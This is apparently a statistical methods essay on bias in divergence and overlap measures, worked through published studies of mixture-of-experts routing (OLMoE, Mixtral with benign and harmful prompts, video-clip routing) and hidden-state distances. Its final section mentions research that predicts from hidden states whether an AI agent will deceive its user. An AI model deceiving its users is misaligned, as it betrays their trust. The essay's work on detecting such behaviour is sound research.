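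After a correction, some estimates are negative, although a true divergence can't be. It is better to report these values and explain that they are consistent with zero, because setting them to zero brings back part of the bias. In the example with 500 samples, suppose a correction has removed the bias completely and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. Setting the negative half to zero raises the average to about 0.003 nats. Averaging over 50 layers still gives about 0.003, because no negative values remain to offset the positive ones.

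A corrected estimate above zero is not evidence of a difference either, because it will be above zero about half the time even if the conditions do not differ. A test needs a threshold that the estimate rarely exceeds by chance. For 128 categories and 500 samples, the chi-squared distribution puts the 5% threshold at 0.077 nats for the plug-in JSD. If the bias of 0.064 is subtracted from the estimate, it must also be subtracted from the threshold, which leaves 0.014. Bâ shows that the two versions of the test always lead to the same decision. Bâ also recommends the corrected estimate for avoiding false positives, but it has that advantage only over comparing the raw estimate with zero. Corrections that add variance make the test worse, so Ince and colleagues advise using the uncorrected estimate to detect a difference and a corrected one to measure its size.

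*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* examines whether the number of spikes in a burst carries information about slow electrical rhythms in the brain. The researchers shuffled each cell's burst sizes 100 times and subtracted the average information value across the shuffles to correct the bias. In a separate test, they counted a cell as informative only if its original value exceeded the largest shuffled value.

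## Expert specialization in OLMoE: subtracting a simulated baseline

Experts in the same layer can process very different numbers of tokens, and a rarely used expert may look specialized only because its sample is small. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, corrected for this when they measured specialization in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model with 16 layers of 64 experts. For each token, the model's router selects 8 experts in each layer. They asked whether an expert handles a broad subject such as biology, surface features such as punctuation, or something else. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics.

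In their study the expert is the condition, and the category is the kind of token it handles.

### Two scores for each expert

Herbst and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into $K$ clusters with k-means, which groups nearby vectors. The vectors came from the output embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token and turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. They used 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. With 5,000, one cluster contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey". They also ran the model on a million tokens of text.

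Let $P_i(c)$ be the share of expert $i$'s tokens that fall in cluster $c$. The score compares these shares with their average over the layer, in which each expert has equal weight:

$$S_i = \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q), \qquad Q(c) = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{j=1}^{64} P_j(c).$$

The scores are in bits. *Routing specialization* counts the tokens that the router sends to the expert. *Functional specialization* counts the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. The researchers find these tokens by multiplying the expert's output by the output embedding matrix, as if it were the model's last hidden state, and taking the tokens with the highest logits. This technique, the logit lens, is unreliable in early layers, so they rely on routing specialization there.

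They report both scores for three experts. One closes LaTeX brackets (layer 15), one supplies terms from role-playing games (layer 14), and one handles fragments of names, especially Asian and African names (layer 9).

| Clusters | LaTeX, routing | LaTeX, functional | Games, routing | Games, functional | Names, routing | Names, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
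| 50 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The games expert mostly receives connecting words such as "and" and "of", and it promotes words such as "raid" and "spell". Its routing score is low because the clusters reflect which word arrived, not the kind of text it came from. A low routing score therefore doesn't show that the router sends an expert a random mix of text.

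### The random expert

To find out how high an expert would score by chance, Herbst and colleagues simulate one that has no specialization:

1. Count the tokens that the real expert processed, $n_i$.
2. Draw $n_i$ clusters at random from the layer average $Q$. (The resulting counts follow a multinomial distribution, the one that describes repeated draws from a bag of marbles.)
3. Turn the counts into shares and compute their JSD from $Q$.
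4. Average the JSD over many such draws, and subtract this average from the real expert's score.

The simulated experts do the job that shuffled labels do in a comparison of two conditions. Their average score is easy to approximate. The simulation treats $Q$ as known exactly, which is like having an infinitely large second sample, so the general bias formula loses one of its two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}] \approx \frac{K-1}{8n} \text{ nats}.$$

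With 1,000 clusters, an unspecialized expert that processed 100,000 tokens scores about 0.001 nats. One that processed 1,000 tokens scores about 0.12 nats (0.18 bits), a hundred times as much, so a ranking by raw score would put rarely used experts near the top. The approximation is less reliable for the second figure because there is only one token per cluster on average. If all clusters are equally likely, the exact average is 0.17 nats (0.24 bits). If cluster sizes are very uneven, it can be much lower, because clusters too rare to appear in the sample add less than the formula assumes. The simulation gives the correct baseline for both equal and uneven cluster sizes without using the formula.

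The error also grows with the number of clusters, which matters for the paper's main conclusion. In the late layers of OLMoE, functional scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But an unspecialized expert that processed 10,000 tokens would score almost exactly zero with 10 clusters and 0.12 bits with 5,000 equally likely clusters, which is more than the games expert's routing score. Without the correction, it would seem to specialize in something very narrow.

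### Do the published scores survive?

It isn't clear whether the scores in the table are before or after subtraction. Herbst and colleagues write that they subtract the baseline "in our analysis and for our plots", but they don't say whether they do so for the tables. The name expert's routing score falls from 0.186 to 0.176 between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters, which is weak evidence that the scores are after subtraction. Subtracting a larger baseline can lower a corrected score, while splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower a raw JSD. But k-means does not build its 5,000 clusters by splitting the 1,000, so a raw score could also fall a little.

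The answer makes little difference for an expert with average use. If a million tokens are each routed to 8 of 64 experts, each expert processes 125,000 tokens on average. With 5,000 clusters, the bias is then about 0.007 bits, which is small compared with the LaTeX expert's functional score of 0.349 and about a ninth of its routing score of 0.065. If that expert had processed only 10,000 tokens, chance alone could account for its whole routing score, but not its functional score.

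The rise in the functional scores is therefore real, but it may not rule out broad subjects, because a true JSD also tends to rise as clusters get finer. The point where the rise stops is better evidence. An expert that promoted all biology terms in their usual proportions would reach its highest score as soon as the clusters separated biology from everything else, and finer clusters would add nothing. The LaTeX expert's score more than doubles between 100 and 1,000 clusters and is still rising at 5,000, so it promotes tokens in a pattern too fine for 100 clusters to capture. This inference requires corrected scores, because the bias keeps rising as clusters are added.

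The low scores at 10 clusters are weaker evidence. Herbst and colleagues argue that broad specialists would score high there, but k-means clusters don't necessarily correspond to subjects. Their one example from the 10-cluster setting is a cluster of word stems such as "analys" and "correl". An expert could specialize in biology and still draw on all ten clusters in roughly normal proportions.

### Where the simulation can go wrong

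The simulated expert draws its tokens independently, but a real expert is more likely to receive a token if it received the previous one. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-30B, which selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. Adjacent tokens share 43% of their experts, compared with 12% if each token's routing were independent of its neighbours'. An expert that receives one token from a passage about beekeeping will probably receive several, so "bee" and "honey" will appear together more often than in independent draws.

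Suppose each passage supplies $m$ tokens to an expert, and the correlation between two of them in whether they fall in a given cluster is $\rho$. The variance of the cluster shares, and with it the bias, is then larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

With 20 tokens per passage and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 10,000 tokens have an effective sample size of about 3,450. With 5,000 equally likely clusters, an unspecialized expert would score about 0.33 bits. Subtracting the simulated baseline would remove 0.12 bits and leave about 0.2 bits of apparent specialization. For the average expert, which has 125,000 tokens, the same correlation would leave only 0.014 bits, so the error mainly affects rarely used experts.

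One remedy is to shift an expert's whole record of selections along the text by a random number of tokens and recompute the score. This preserves runs of consecutive selections but matches them with unrelated passages.

Treating $Q$ as known is a smaller problem, and the error can go in either direction. The layer average comes from the same text as the expert's own sample, so an unspecialized expert that gets an eighth of all tokens will resemble that average more closely than a fresh draw would. This makes the simulated baseline about an eighth too high. Rarely used experts have the opposite effect, because they add sampling noise to the average and count as much in it as any other expert. Even if ten of the 64 experts had processed only 1,000 tokens each, this would raise the other experts' scores by about 0.002 bits at 5,000 clusters.

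Equal weighting also means that the score measures how an expert differs from the other experts, which isn't quite the same as how its tokens differ from ordinary text. More data would not change this. In a layer with two experts, the first might process 90% of the tokens, half of them numbers, and the second the remaining 10%, all numbers. Numbers would then make up 55% of the text but 75% of the equally weighted average. The first expert would score 0.049 bits against that average but only 0.002 bits against the text as a whole.

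The correction can also remove too much, as shuffle subtraction does when two conditions share no category. An expert whose tokens all fall in a single cluster has no sampling error in its shares. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 equally likely clusters, its raw score of 0.99 bits is correct, but the simulation would still subtract 0.24 bits. So for rarely used experts, the corrected score is good for detecting specialization but poor for measuring how much there is. The value that only 5% of the simulated scores exceed can serve as a threshold for detection, and finding it requires no further simulations.

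Dividing JSD by its maximum doesn't remove sampling error. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing entropy falls from layer to layer in their models and that this trend dominated their plots of JSD. They therefore divided each JSD by $\ln N$ minus the average entropy of the two distributions, where $N$ is the number of experts. This divisor is an upper limit on the JSD for distributions with those entropies, and using it makes layers with even and uneven routing easier to compare. But if routing were perfectly even under both conditions, the JSD and the divisor would both consist only of sampling error. The divisor would be about twice as large, so the result would be about 0.5 however much data the researchers collected. Real routing is never perfectly even, so the ratio does shrink with more data, but a value above zero still needs a baseline subtracted from it.

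### Overlap between sets of experts

Many studies count the experts that two tokens share instead of comparing distributions. Some of this overlap also arises by chance. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, each expert in the second set would have an 8/128 chance of being in the first, so the sets would share 0.5 experts on average. For $k$ of $N$ experts, the expected overlap is $k^2/N$. Unlike the bias in JSD, this chance overlap does not shrink as the number of tokens grows.

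*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* subtracts this number from the observed overlap $o$ and rescales the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The score is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical sets. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form. The correction makes models comparable. Two tokens share 25% of their experts by chance in Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8, but only 3% in DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256. An observed overlap of 40% therefore gives a score of 0.20 in Mixtral and 0.38 in DeepSeek-R1.

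However, $k^2/N$ assumes that the router uses all experts equally often. If some are more popular, unrelated tokens will share experts more often. When expert $e$ is selected for a fraction $p_e$ of tokens, two independent tokens share $\sum_e p_e^2$ experts on average, which is never less than $k^2/N$. In Qwen3-30B, Ranjan and colleagues found that the expected overlap rises from 6.3% with even use to 11.9% with the real popularities. Two unrelated tokens in that model would therefore score about 0.06 instead of 0.

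This does not undermine the main finding of *Probing Semantic Routing*, which is a difference between two groups of sentence pairs with the same chance level, so the chance level cancels out. The same applies to the paper's second experiment, which replaces one word in a fixed sentence with either a synonym or a word with a different meaning. For example, "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" becomes "splendid" or "notable". In all six models, the synonym shares more experts with the original word than the other word does. A wrong chance level would slightly change the scale of that difference but not its direction.

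The choice of baseline matters much more when a study reports overlap as a multiple of chance. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) finds that consecutive tokens share nearly twice as many experts as $k^2/N$, the number expected if all experts were used equally, and concludes that their routing is correlated. The conclusion is very likely right, but a factor of two can't establish it, because in Qwen3-30B the greater popularity of some experts accounts for a factor of 1.9 by itself. The measured overlap in that model is almost seven times the level expected under equal use, and 3.6 times the level expected once popularity is included. Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design?*, measured nearly the same overlap in this model, 44%, but reports it as only twice chance because the paper gives the chance level as 22%. Suram's traces come from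 four kinds of text, including code and medical writing. If the chance level was computed within each kind, that may explain why it is higher, since text on a single subject uses fewer experts.

For more complicated measures of overlap, comparing unrelated texts is often easier than deriving a chance level. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) examined written solutions to 30 math competition problems. For each solution, it took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing, and it measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. Solutions that two different models wrote to the same problem overlapped by about 60%. Solutions that one model wrote to different problems overlapped by about as much, so the 60% is not strong evidence that the problem determines the experts. This baseline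 includes the effects of expert popularity, set size and the general style of mathematical writing, which $k^2/N$ leaves out.

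## Benign and harmful prompts in Mixtral: shuffling the labels

A study that compares two groups of prompts can get its baseline from the prompts themselves, without simulation. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) gave 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts to Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers of 8 experts, to test whether its routing differs between the two groups. The router selects two experts per layer for each token. For each prompt, Siddiky counted how often the router selected each expert and divided by the total selections in that layer, so the eight shares in a layer sum to 1 and average 0.125. Averaging the shares over the ten prompts in a group gives one number per group for each of the 256 layer–expert pairs.

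Most summary statistics are nearly the same for the two groups. The 176 most used pairs cover 80% of the routing in the benign group, and the 174 most used cover 80% in the harmful group. The most used pair has a share of 0.276 in one group and 0.270 in the other. Even the direction of the small differences is inconsistent, since harmful prompts look slightly more concentrated by the 80% count but slightly less concentrated when Siddiky ranks the pairs for each prompt separately (154 pairs for harmful prompts and 151 for benign ones).

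One summary that does differ greatly is the position of the largest drop between neighbours in the ranked list. Siddiky found it after the first pair in the benign group and after the 254th in the harmful group. This difference probably means little, because when a list declines smoothly, many drops are about the same size, and a tiny change can move the largest one from one end to the other.

Siddiky subtracted each pair's benign average from its harmful average to find experts that favour one group. A pair counts as "malicious-dominant" or "benign-dominant" if the gap is at least 0.05 in either direction and the larger average is at least about 0.08. Siddiky calls this rule a heuristic, and chose both thresholds by inspecting the gaps and averages for values that would isolate a small set of clearly separated experts. The rule labels 18 pairs malicious-dominant, 22 benign-dominant and the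 other 216 shared. Siddiky concludes that most experts serve both groups but that "a limited subset shows clear group preference". The claim of group preference needs a baseline, because the same rule would also label some pairs as dominant if both groups contained only benign prompts.

### How many pairs would pass the threshold by chance?

Suppose that the router uses all eight experts equally often and ignores whether a prompt is harmful. It then selects a given expert for a quarter of tokens. Over $T$ independent tokens, that expert's share of the selections has a variance of $3/(64T)$. Averaging over ten prompts divides the variance by 10, and subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles it, so the gap has a standard deviation of

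$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{10} \cdot \frac{3}{64T}} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{320\,T}} .$$

With 20 tokens per prompt, the standard deviation is 0.022, so the threshold of 0.05 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. About 2% of the 256 pairs, or 5, will pass it by chance. The second condition excludes hardly any of them, because the average share is 0.125.

The assumption of equal use is reasonable for Mixtral. Ranjan and colleagues calculate that two independent tokens would share 25.3% of their experts in this model, against 25% if use were perfectly equal. The assumption of independent tokens is worse. In Mixtral's answers to a set of test questions, adjacent tokens share 35.5% of their experts, and tokens four positions apart still share 28.8%. If $o$ is the observed overlap and $o_0$ the overlap of independent tokens, the correlation between two tokens in whether they use a given expert is

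$$\rho = \frac{o - o_0}{1 - o_0},$$

which gives 0.14 for adjacent tokens and 0.05 for tokens four apart. Averaged over all pairs of tokens in a 20-token prompt, the correlation is about 0.03 if it vanishes beyond four positions and about 0.06 if it stays at 0.05.

Correlation multiplies the variance by $1 + (T-1)\rho$, as it did for the passages in the OLMoE case. The table uses a normal approximation to estimate how many of the 256 pairs would pass the threshold on average if routing did not depend on harmfulness.

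| Tokens per prompt | Independent tokens | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 45 | 60 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 13 | 34 |

Siddiky labelled 40 pairs but does not report how long the prompts were. A one-sentence request often has 10 to 20 tokens, and at that length a correlation of 0.05 would produce 25 to 45 labelled pairs by chance. If the prompts had 50 tokens, the same correlation would produce only 13, and 40 would be harder to attribute to chance. The number will also vary a lot between sets of prompts, because pairs in the same layer depend on each other. Any text that all 20 prompts share, such as chat-format markers, would lower the figures in the table. The 40 pairs may therefore be mostly or entirely chance, but this calculation can't establish that.

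### The permutation test

A permutation test would settle it much better, because it measures the chance level on the actual prompts. For Siddiky's comparison it would work like this:

1. Compute a statistic with the real labels, for example the number of pairs with a gap of at least 0.05.
2. Put the 20 prompts in random order, and call the first ten "benign" and the other ten "harmful".
3. Recompute the statistic, including every step that uses the labels.
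4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such shuffles}}{B + 1}.$$

The test needs only the 20 tables of shares, so nobody would have to run the model again.

If the labels make no difference, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ values. The probability that it is among the top $r$ is therefore $r/(B+1)$. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because it counts the real labelling along with the $B$ shuffled ones.

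Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that researchers and software in genetics often leave the 1 out and report the plain share of shuffles that reach the real value. That share can be zero, which can't happen in a test that goes through all labellings, because the real one is among them. The plain share also produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and no real difference, it is 0.05 or less in 2 of 21 cases, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the plain share with 500 shuffles, where the smallest correct value would be 1/501.

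The mistake hardly matters for a single test with many shuffles, but it is serious across thousands of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and no correction for multiple tests can remove a zero. Kimi K3 has about 82,000 layer–expert pairs, so the same procedure would give about 82 of them a p-value of zero even if routing were identical in both conditions.

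*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the formula with the added 1 is exact only if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real labelling. Most software draws shuffles at random and may draw the same one twice, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. For two groups of five and 100 random shuffles, none of which reaches the real value, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099.

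The test needs no bias formula because the shuffled data have the same bias as the real data. Every shuffle uses the same prompts, with the same lengths and experts, and keeps the group sizes fixed. Under the null hypothesis, any rare experts or correlated tokens within a prompt raise the shuffled values as much as the real one.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If a researcher chooses the threshold after seeing the gaps, the choice depends on the labels, so the researcher must repeat it for every shuffle. Nobody can inspect 10,000 tables by eye, so the threshold has to come from a fixed rule or be chosen before looking at the data. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on the internal states of language models, refits the classifier for each of 1,000 shuffles and also repeats the selection of any setting that the original analysis chose using the labels.

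A small p-value would not show that harmfulness caused the difference, since the harmful prompts might also be longer or include more questions. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length and format could rule out some of these explanations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether a model's output vectors reflect categories of meaning, and in one control it shuffles category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface features.

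### Why the shuffle must move whole prompts

The labels should be shuffled between whole prompts, because the prompt is the exchangeable unit, meaning the item whose label could have been different without changing anything else under the null hypothesis. The argument for the p-value requires that every shuffled labelling could have occurred instead of the real one. There are many more tokens than prompts, but shuffling the labels of single tokens would break this requirement, because every token takes its label from its prompt.

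Neuroscientists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) defines it as treating observations as independent when they are not. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which didn't give enough information to be sure.

In *Analyzing Clustered Data*, Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016) show how treating related measurements as independent can exaggerate the evidence for an effect. They measured the size of many neurons in each of several mice, which had received either fatty acids or a control solution. When they treated every neuron as an independent observation, neurons in the fatty-acid group were an estimated 3.15 units larger, with a p-value of 0.099. Four analyses that took account of the mouse gave p-values between 0.53 and 0.93. In one of them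 the estimate was still 3.15, but its standard error rose from 1.90 to 4.73, about what they would expect from a sixth as many independent neurons. Tokens in routing data are grouped by prompt, just as these neurons are grouped by mouse.

The size of the problem depends on the intracluster correlation $\rho$, which is the variance between clusters divided by the total variance (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015, *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*). It is 0 if tokens from one prompt are no more alike than tokens from different prompts, and 1 if all tokens within a prompt are identical. The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tokens per prompt.

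Take 20 prompts of 50 tokens per condition and a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 tokens carry as much information as $1000/5.9 \approx 170$ independent ones. In a layer with 128 experts and no real difference, the bias formula gives an average JSD of $127/4000 \approx 0.03$ nats for 1,000 independent tokens but $127/(4 \times 170) \approx 0.19$ nats for 170. (The second figure is rough, because 170 tokens are few for 128 experts.)

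If a researcher shuffles the labels of individual tokens, the shuffled divergences will average about 0.03 nats with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the 5% threshold will be just under 0.04. The divergence with the original labels will be around 0.19, so the test will give a statistically significant result almost every time, even though there is no true difference. Shuffling the labels of whole prompts keeps each prompt's 50 tokens together. The shuffled divergences will then also be around 0.19, and the test will give a false positive the intended 5% of the time.

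A correlation of 0.1 isn't a pessimistic choice for such a layer. In Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer, the overlaps that Ranjan and colleagues measured imply a correlation of 0.35 between adjacent tokens and 0.22 between tokens four positions apart.

Longer prompts increase the effective sample size only slightly. With a correlation of 0.1, it can never exceed $20/0.1 = 200$ for 20 prompts. Doubling each prompt to 100 tokens raises it only from 170 to 183, whereas doubling the number of prompts raises it to 339.

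Sometimes the exchangeable unit is larger than a prompt. If a researcher writes ten harmful prompts by filling in one template, the prompts will resemble one another, much as tokens within a prompt do. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, each scenario has several test items, and each item has one of four labels. For each shuffle, the study draws one random reassignment of the four labels per scenario and applies it to all of that scenario's items.

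### The chance level depends on the layer

The router repeats its choices much more in some layers than in others. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the router's first-choice expert is the same for two consecutive tokens, across eight kinds of text including Wikipedia articles and computer code. Even, random routing would give a rate of 12.5%. The measured rate was 13.6% to 14.9% in the first layer, 23.6% to 28.4% in the middle of the network, and 19.7% to 26.3% in the last layer. If all experts are chosen equally often, these rates correspond to correlations between adjacent tokens of about 0.01 to 0.03 in the first layer and 0.13 to 0.18 in the middle.

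Ranjan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-30B. In its first layer, adjacent tokens share 9.4% of their experts, barely more than the 8.9% expected for independent tokens. In the middle layers, they share about four times as many as expected. In the last layer, they share 23%, compared with an expected 14%.

A fixed threshold therefore has a different false-positive rate in each layer. For 20-token prompts, if the average correlation within a prompt is 0.01 in the first layer and 0.1 in a middle layer, about 3% of pairs will pass Siddiky's threshold by chance in the first layer and about 17% in the middle one. A plot of labelled experts by layer would then peak in the middle, and a reader could easily take the peak as the depth at which the model detects harmful requests. Siddiky names the four strongest pairs for each group, and six of these eight are in layers 6 to 16. Either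 uneven false-positive rates or a real difference in those layers would tend to produce this pattern.

Shuffling whole prompts takes care of this too, provided the researcher compares each layer with its own shuffled values. (Reporting only the layer with the largest difference requires a further step, which a later case explains.)

### Paired prompts

Some studies match every harmful prompt with a benign one, as Zhang and colleagues did. The shuffle should then keep the pairs intact. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels.

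Shuffling the labels freely across all the prompts would ignore the matching. Most of the variation in routing comes from topic and wording, which the matching holds nearly constant. A free shuffle brings this variation back, because one group gets more prompts on some topics by chance. The shuffled values are then too large, and the test can miss a real difference.

The test also needs a statistic that can change when the labels are swapped. JSD is symmetric, so swapping the labels within pairs leaves the average within-pair JSD the same. If Zhang and colleagues tested their matched-pair average of 0.1006 this way, every shuffle would give exactly 0.1006 and the p-value would be 1. Swapping labels does change the JSD between the pooled routing of all harmful prompts and the pooled routing of all benign ones, as well as the average gap for a single expert.

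Pairing also arises when a researcher runs the same question under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. Aarts and colleagues distinguish two designs. In the first, each cluster belongs to one condition, like a mouse with a given genotype or one of Siddiky's prompts. In the second, each cluster contains both conditions, like an animal that supplies both treated and untreated cells. In their simulations of the second design, ignoring variation in the effect between clusters can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to between 20% and 50%. A system prompt may well shift routing one way for some questions and the opposite way for others, so thousands of tokens from five questions provide only five observations of its typical effect. If the effect is constant and only the overall level varies between clusters, ignoring the clusters makes the test less sensitive instead.

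*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) applies a similar shuffle to attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens. It compares heads that retrieve information from a long text with heads that don't. Heads in the same layer receive the same input and are not independent, so the study shuffles the two labels only within each layer, 10,000 times. It treats a moderate effect size with a non-significant p-value as a sign of pseudoreplication. That combination may indicate pseudoreplication, but it can also occur when the effect is real and there are too few independent units to detect it.

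### What a handful of prompts can show

There are 252 ways to divide ten prompts into two groups of five. If swapping the group labels leaves the statistic unchanged, as it does for JSD with equal groups, each value occurs at least twice, so the smallest attainable p-value is $2/252 \approx 0.008$. With four prompts per group it is $2/70 \approx 0.03$. With three it is $2/20 = 0.1$, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level however large the difference is. Pairing the prompts reduces the number of possible labellings further. Five pairs allow only 32, which makes the smallest p-value $2/32 = 0.0625$, so a paired study needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

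Drawing more shuffles doesn't remove this limit, because in 10,000 random shuffles of two groups of five, the real division or its mirror image will come up about 80 times. Too few shuffles add another limit. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles per category in one analysis, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, and a result reaches the 5% level only if it is more extreme than all 20 shuffled results.

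Siddiky's 20 prompts can be divided in 184,756 ways, which is enough for the shuffling test, but the test has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real difference. With 20 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.05, the gap for a single expert has a standard deviation of 0.030. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 0.085. The expert's share would have to rise from 12.5% in one group to 21% in the other. Correcting for tests of all 256 pairs would increase the required gap further.

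A non-significant result from these prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the router handles harmful requests the same way as other requests. With 100 prompts per group, the smallest detectable gap for a single expert would fall to about 0.027.

### RoMod: 23,582 video clips

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had far more data in *RoMod*. They ran videos of violence and accidents through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 40 layers of 256 experts that accepts images as well as text, to test whether its routing depends on the type of event. For each of six types, including explosions, fights and riots, they averaged the routing distributions of all clips. They then computed the JSD between every two types and averaged it over 20 layers. The mean over all pairs was 0.048 nats.

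To test this value, they shuffled the event labels among the 23,582 clips 2,000 times. No shuffled value reached 0.048. They used the p-value formula with the added 1, which gives $1/2001 \approx 0.0005$, and noted that this is the smallest p-value 2,000 shuffles allow.

The weakness is that the test shuffles clips rather than whole videos. Huang and colleagues cut each video into consecutive clips of 24 frames, so one film of a riot can supply dozens of clips with the same crowd, street and lighting, all labelled "riot". Shuffling spreads these clips over all six types, which could not have happened in the real data. Clips from one video are related in the way tokens from one prompt are, so the clips are probably not exchangeable.

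Suppose, for example, that the clips came from 500 videos and that two clips from the same video had a correlation of 0.5. The 23,582 clips would then carry about as much information as 980 independent ones, and the average divergence expected by chance would be about 24 times the average from the clip-level shuffle. Whether 0.048 would still be unusually large depends on how small the shuffled values were. We can't tell that from the p-value, which would be 0.0005 whether they were just below 0.048 or a hundred times smaller.

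Huang and colleagues also tested each pair of event types separately, and all 15 comparisons gave 0.0005. They pooled the clips of two types and split them at random into groups of equal size. An even split has the smallest bias, so this adds a second error if the real groups were unequal. With 3,000 clips of one type and 300 of the other, the chance divergence between the real groups would be three times as large as between two groups of 1,650. The shuffled groups should have the same sizes as the real ones.

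Another result in the paper is better evidence that routing responds to what a video shows. Huang and colleagues picked the 20 experts whose use best separated abnormal from normal clips in one collection of videos, then tested them unchanged on a second collection. The best of them reached an AUROC of 0.837. Similarity between clips of one video can't explain this, since the second collection consists of different videos. The figure is somewhat too high, though, because it is the best of 20. The result also doesn't show whether routing differs among types of abnormal event. Such differences are plausible, since explosions and fights look very different. The researchers could test for them by shuffling the event labels among whole videos, so that all clips from a video still share one label.

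## Predicting deception in agents: distances between hidden states

Researchers can count routing choices by category, but two hidden states are almost never identical, so they compare hidden states by measuring distances between sets of vectors. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such a distance in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* to predict, several steps ahead, whether an AI agent would deceive its user. Chance inflates distances between vectors much as it inflates divergences between counts, and the effect is large when the vectors have thousands of coordinates.

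### Two averages in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent coordinates, and each coordinate follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for both honest and deceptive answers. A researcher averages 100 vectors from each condition. In any one coordinate, the gap between the two averages has a variance of $\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100} = 0.02$, so a typical gap is only 0.14. But the squared distance adds up the squared gaps in all $d$ coordinates:

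$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x - \bar y\|^2 = \frac{2d}{n} = \frac{2 \times 4096}{100} \approx 82 .$$

The averages are therefore about 9 standard deviations apart, although the conditions do not differ. New samples would give nearly the same distance, because its standard deviation is only 0.1.

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, give the general formula. For samples of size $n$ and $m$ from distributions with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$,

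$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x - \bar y\|^2 = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_Q)}{m},$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The last two terms are the bias.

This bias can hide an important difference. Suppose deception shifts the hidden state by 3 standard deviations in a single direction. Anyone who knew the direction could rank a random deceptive answer above a random honest one 98% of the time. But the shift adds only 9 to the squared distance of 82, so the distance rises from 9.05 to 9.53.

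A simple correction is to subtract, for each condition, the sum of the coordinates' sample variances divided by the sample size. In the example, this leaves about 9 if the shift is there and about 0 if it isn't, with a standard deviation of about 2.

Correlations between coordinates do not change the bias, but they make the squared distance vary more between samples. If all the variation were spread equally over 10 directions instead of 4,096, the standard deviation of the squared distance would rise from 2% to 45% of its average. A researcher therefore can't judge from the number of coordinates alone how large a distance would be surprising.

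### The Fréchet distance between sets of images

Researchers who build image generators met the same bias when they began to score them by network activations. They pass real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and record 2,048 activations per image. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares both the means and the covariance matrices of the two sets:

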